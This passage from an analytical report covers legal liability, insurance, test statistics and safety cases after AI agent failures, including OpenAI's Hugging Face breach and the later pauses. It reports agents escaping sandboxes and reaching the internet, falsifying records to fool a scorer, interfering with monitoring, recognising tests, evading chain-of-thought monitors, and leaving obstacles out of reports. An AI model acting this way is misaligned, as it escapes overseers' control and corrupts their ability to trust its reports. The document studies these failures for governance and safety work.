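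LASST also relies on a state law in force since January 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This rules out the most direct legal use of Matthias's argument, but a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

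LASST's claim that it was itself harmed may be the weakest part of its case. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the group says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. The computer-crime statute provides compensation for the owners or lessees of the affected computers and data. LASST instead wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems and to change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

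California's attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, so the state does not face this difficulty. The suit he filed on 16 November was the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which is a condition that harms a whole community. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended the breach. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

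The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. At least one allegation conflicts with the published record. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on its own network that led staff to Hugging Face's credentials. A trial could settle such conflicts by requiring sworn testimony, which the outside investigators OpenAI invited could not do.

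IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each misleading statement, and could also make OpenAI give up profits. But a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

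Other cases may settle points that matter for AI agents. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the suit's claims, so the case may help decide whether a model is a product. In November nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026). Their task is much harder because they want a judge to act on catastrophes that have not happened.

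### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

Between businesses, a contract often determines who pays before anyone considers negligence. One large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). If the hosting company had signed such terms, it would probably have to compensate the bookkeeping firm without recovering anything from the developer.

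The bookkeeping firm never agreed to those terms, so they would not stop it from suing the developer directly. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers to contract out of their liability to an injured person. But the terms can still put the loss on the wrong party. The hosting company can restrict the agent's permissions, but only the developer can change its training. If the contract makes the hosting company pay for faults in both, the developer has less reason to correct faults in the training.

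### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $50 million. Society would benefit from a $200 million precaution that removes the risk, but the developer would expect to lose money by paying for it. Shareholders have even less reason to worry, because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested.

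After an irrecoverable loss of control, there may be no court to hear a claim and no one to bring it. The threat of a lawsuit would then deter nobody, however large the potential damages. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary liability does not account for most of the expected harm it ought to deter.

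### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for those catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such a case, in which a misaligned system reveals itself by doing limited harm, when a more patient one would have waited until it could do far more. Compensation for the limited harm alone would not make the developer pay for the disaster it risked.

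*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states the aim: developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. A simplified version of the calculation is

punitive damages = qH / p,

where H is the harm in a catastrophe that no court could compensate, q is its probability, and p is the probability of a near miss that leads to an award.

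Suppose deploying a system has a one in a million chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm H is $10 trillion and the expected harm qH is $10 million. If there is a 1% chance of a near miss that leads to an award, the punitive damages should be $10 million / 0.01, or $1 billion. The developer faces an expected bill of $10 million, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. If only half as many near misses led to an award, the chance would fall to 0.5% and the damages would have to be $2 billion.

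Under the proposal, damages for a small failure would depend heavily on its cause. If the maintenance agent deleted the database because it misread an outdated label, the deletion is little evidence of catastrophic risk and should lead to little beyond compensation. The same loss might justify enormous damages if the agent deleted the database knowingly and hid the fact. A court would need evidence from reruns and training to tell these cases apart, and developers would have a strong reason to dispute that evidence.

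It would also need a value for q, and experts' estimates of q differ by far more than a factor of a thousand. In the example, a thousandfold difference changes the award from $1 billion to $1 million. Weil's scheme can work with rough estimates, but an estimate that depends mostly on which expert testifies would be hard to defend legally.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss in the example did $500,000 of damage, the ratio would be 2,000 to 1. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award any punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages and wants to change it. Legislation could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional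 limit on the ratio.

Developers might respond to liability for small failures by preventing those failures without reducing the danger of a large one, for example by training agents to avoid whatever attracts lawsuits. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make damages depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of incident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but measuring this would require knowing how small failures relate to large ones, which is among the least settled questions in the field. Developers would also have a reason to conceal near misses, and they hold most of the records.

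Weil concedes that the expectation of liability will not do enough to deter the worst outcomes if they are unlikely to be preceded by near misses. Yudkowsky and Soares fear outcomes of this kind. Weil's proposal suits Christiano's view, in which moderate failures come before catastrophic ones.

Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. One advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance which precaution works best. But it gives developers the right incentive only to the extent that courts can calculate the damages and developers can pay them.

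### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could help ensure that developers can pay damages. By February 2026, Weil's framework included compulsory cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an event announcement from Harvard College (2026). A developer would have to buy the cover before any harm occurred, and an insurer facing a possible $1 billion award would want evidence that the risk was low.

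The Washington panel discussed the Price–Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power, as a model. The operator of each large US reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor they run, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do. For the most serious accidents, operators also waive some legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

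A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But about 95 reactors share the nuclear pool, while only a few companies develop the most capable models. To raise $16 billion, five developers would have to risk about $3 billion each. AI developers also use similar methods and copy one another's products, so one weakness could produce claims against several of them at once.

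Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay for damage above it. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or roughly twelve times the American pool. A cap on AI liability would bring back the problem Weil wants to solve, since developers would have no financial reason to care about harm above the cap. Without a cap, private insurers might refuse to offer cover.

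Insurers set prices for fire and car insurance using long records of past losses. They have few records of agents escaping control and none of a catastrophe, so their premiums could be little more than guesses. No payout would help after an irrecoverable loss. Compulsory insurance could still prevent some harm, because an insurer that refused cover would in effect stop the developer from running the model. The insurer would have to decide largely on evidence supplied by the developer.

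## Deploying when the cause is uncertain

After an unexplained failure, a developer usually has to decide what to do with the model before anyone finds the cause. The developer can stop using the model, resume with restrictions or release it as planned. A thorough investigation may take months, and commercial schedules are much shorter. OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

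### Removing the cause, blocking the route and limiting the damage

Suppose the hosting company wants to put its maintenance agent back to work. The developer could remove the cause by retraining the model so that it no longer treats deletion as a quick way to clear a warning. The company could block the route this failure took by correcting the outdated label that misled the agent. It could also withdraw the agent's permission to delete live data, which would limit the damage from other mistakes too.

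Removing the cause protects every customer, but it requires the most evidence. The developer has to show that removing the suspected cause stops the behaviour, even in situations unlike the original one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a favourable case from February 2026. During training, the company's Mythos Preview model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned the habit and changed the tasks that had taught it. This lost only three days of training because Anthropic had noticed the habit early.

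A developer that blocks a route has to show that the route is closed, which is easy to test, and that the agent cannot find another, which is harder to test. Before restarting its evaluations on 7 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but agents found a new one within hours.

A developer can limit the damage an agent could do without knowing what caused the failure. But the developer has to show that the limits hold even if the agent tries to get past them, and that any harm still possible within them is tolerable. For example, an agent that can only read databases can't delete one, but it can still leak what it reads.

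Developers often test a new safeguard on old failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added a monitor that could pause a session, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. These results are good evidence about the kinds of failure the company had already seen, and it restored limited access on that basis. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its responders traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

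### What a clean test can show

Suppose the developer runs the repaired maintenance agent 10,000 times and sees no deletions. If each run has a chance p of ending in a deletion, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.0003.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The developer can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 0.03% of runs. But a rate just under that limit would still produce about 300 deletions in a million runs.

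If the failure was rare, the test may not even show that the repair worked. Suppose the original agent deleted live data an average of once in 10,000 runs. Without any repair, a test of 10,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of showing no deletions. The developer would need about 30,000 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident of any improvement.

The bound also assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose the agent misbehaves only on impossible tasks, and these make up 1% of the test. Only 100 of the 10,000 runs are relevant, so the rule puts the failure rate on impossible tasks below 3%. If 5% of customers' tasks are impossible, the overall bound is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or up to 1,500 failures in a million runs.

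The bound is weaker still if the model recognises tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 1,000 runs are informative, and the bound for runs it takes to be real rises to 0.003. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no bound. The developer can't reliably correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Whether GPT-6 Astra appears safer than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute used a different simulation, with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise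 concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%.

The two tests therefore ranked the models in opposite orders. The institute cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation, and OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. So neither the 29.2% nor the zero is a forecast of behavior in real use.

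### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its reasons were the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

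The company used the two weeks to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence that the model would behave well, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run exploited a network misconfiguration and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If this alert counted as severe, staff took several times longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

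OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use by its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. It had teams of agents try to break out of the research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, without live internet access for training.

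OpenAI reported that after this work it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is narrow because it does not rule out routes that take more effort. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the repairs. That month, agents also interfered with OpenAI's safety monitoring in two incidents whose motive the company could not establish.

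New incidents followed both resumptions, although the September escape, in which one agent queried a chatbot, was far smaller than the July breach, in which hundreds joined an attack on another company. Better monitoring probably helped to limit the damage, but nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI had removed the agents' tendency to look for ways to escape.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

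OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release because of its test results. The model was not involved in the September escape. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the decline while continuing to refine the underlying model.

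Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating why the model left obstacles out.

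OpenAI withheld one model partly because the model misreported its work, then released another with a similar, unexplained fault. The decisions are consistent if the later fault was milder. If so, the company's standard for release depends on how badly a model behaves and how well safeguards contain it, not on whether anyone can explain the behaviour.

### Anthropic's pause and partial resumption

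On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during an outside company's evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant they did. Days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

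Before resuming its own evaluations, it added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also required outside evaluators to use sealed environments, monitor runs as they happen and confirm that every task can be solved. Evaluators also had to tell the model not to use the internet, which is safer than telling it that no connection exists. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some tasks still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

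Anthropic resumed before it had finished diagnosing the failures. It suspected that the models had used motivated reasoning to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that they were recklessly willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet determined how far the models knew they were on the real internet.

Researchers tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The original version and several released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this behavior, but weaker evidence that it did so in the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that it was probably part of the cause.

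In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a broken hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. This should help it catch the same failure in future, but the company still finds it hard to identify a model's most worrying behaviour before release.

### What a safety case has to argue

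*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the maintenance agent, the main claim might be that it will not cause a lasting loss of customers' data. The supporting argument could be that the agent has no permission to delete live data, that it cannot obtain that permission, and that a backup would survive if it did. Each step needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which one is weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. The July breach shows why, since the model behind most of it was never meant for release.

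On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed practices that could support such arguments for reinforcement learning, though not for deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, so that the model is less inclined to misbehave. They should contain the model in case it still does, and use their own models to attack the containment. They should also monitor the model well enough to pause a run before it does harm. The proposal includes limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training must stop.

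OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced them internally and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the September proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out fully.

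A safety case can be sound even when the root cause is unknown, if none of its steps depends on the model's motives. The argument about the maintenance agent holds whether the agent misread a label or lied about it, as long as it cannot obtain the permission or reach the backup. In 2024 Anthropic sketched arguments for a harder situation, in which the developer cannot rule out that the model could undermine monitoring or deliberately do badly on tests.

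An unexplained disposition may defeat several safeguards at once. A model that looks for ways out of containment may also hide its search, so a developer can't treat containment and monitoring as independent. Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading some monitoring. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even with the same safeguards.

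### What the law requires developers to report

| Rules | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None, only a short description and the reason the event qualifies |
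| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same events, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | None |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | A root-cause analysis, including contributing factors and failed safeguards |

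California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The July breach injured nobody and cost far less, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents falsified records to fool a scorer, and the evaluation was not designed to provoke this. But deception qualifies only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and OpenAI could dispute that it has. The deletion of a bookkeeping firm's database would clearly not qualify.

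The European code covers more kinds of harm and is the only one of the three to require an explanation. It binds only the companies that sign it, although the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The code may also not cover failures inside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's processes for complying with European and Californian rules to released models, and to internal models only in some cases involving evasion of oversight.

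None of these rules makes a developer wait for an explanation before using a model again. The European code lets a signatory proceed if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the most serious risks. OpenAI has since asked for common severity levels and reporting thresholds, but according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, its proposal would not automatically create mandatory reviews before release.

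### Whether to wait for an explanation

Two airliner crashes in 1954 are a good argument for waiting to redeploy a system until the cause of its failure is known. In January a Comet, the first jet airliner, crashed near the Italian island of Elba. The airline BOAC grounded its Comets, and engineers who could not find the cause modified everything they thought might be responsible. Flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. Investigators eventually found that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin's metal, which none of the modifications had addressed.

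OpenAI's restart on 7 July followed a similar course. Repairs based on a guess protect against the failures engineers expect, and an unexplained failure is evidence that they may be expecting the wrong ones. Anthropic similarly writes that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". Those who would require an explanation before deployment can also argue that developers are most likely to investigate properly while a release depends on it.

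Others hold that containment and experience are enough, or the best anyone can do. Doctors were able to use anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked because they could watch each patient and adjust the dose. OpenAI makes a similar argument for iterative deployment, since limited use of its long-running model revealed failures that its tests had missed. A staged release, which starts with a few users and expands if little goes wrong, also avoids some problems with the rule of three, because the tasks are real. But early users may not resemble later ones, and anything that goes wrong does real harm.

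A strict requirement to establish the cause of a failure before releasing a model could also keep a useful model out of use indefinitely, since current methods often can't do this. It might also make explanations worse, because developers would have a strong reason to accept the first plausible cause.

Delay also has more immediate drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Those sums are small for such a company, and losing ground to competitors probably matters more. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards on 30 November (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence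 to preserve human control*, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring, before building more powerful systems. OpenAI left open who would enforce this.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the length of a pause matters less than whether developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. That seems right, but the standard should depend on what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A company can reasonably run a maintenance agent with an unexplained fault if the agent can reach only data the company can restore. The case for waiting is much stronger for a model that can find new flaws in its own containment, because that ability undermines the evidence that the containment will hold.

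### Making the next failure explainable

A developer that resumes to learn from experience should first make sure it could explain another failure. It would need transcripts that agents cannot alter, and OpenAI's September proposal recommends storage in which nobody can change a record once it is written. The developer should also keep the model's weights, earlier checkpoints, training tasks and scores, along with enough of each run's environment to repeat the run. Someone on duty must have the authority to stop a run, and terms of access for outside investigators should be agreed before they are needed.

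The developer could test these preparations with a drill. One team would plant a fault in an agent and let it fail in a sealed copy of the real system. A second team, told only what harm occurred, would identify the run, find the decisive step and design a rerun to distinguish a mistake from a knowing breach. The hosting company could run a smaller drill in an afternoon, using a copy of a database and an outdated label. If the second team could not trace the failure to the label, the company would have little reason to expect a better diagnosis after a real deletion.
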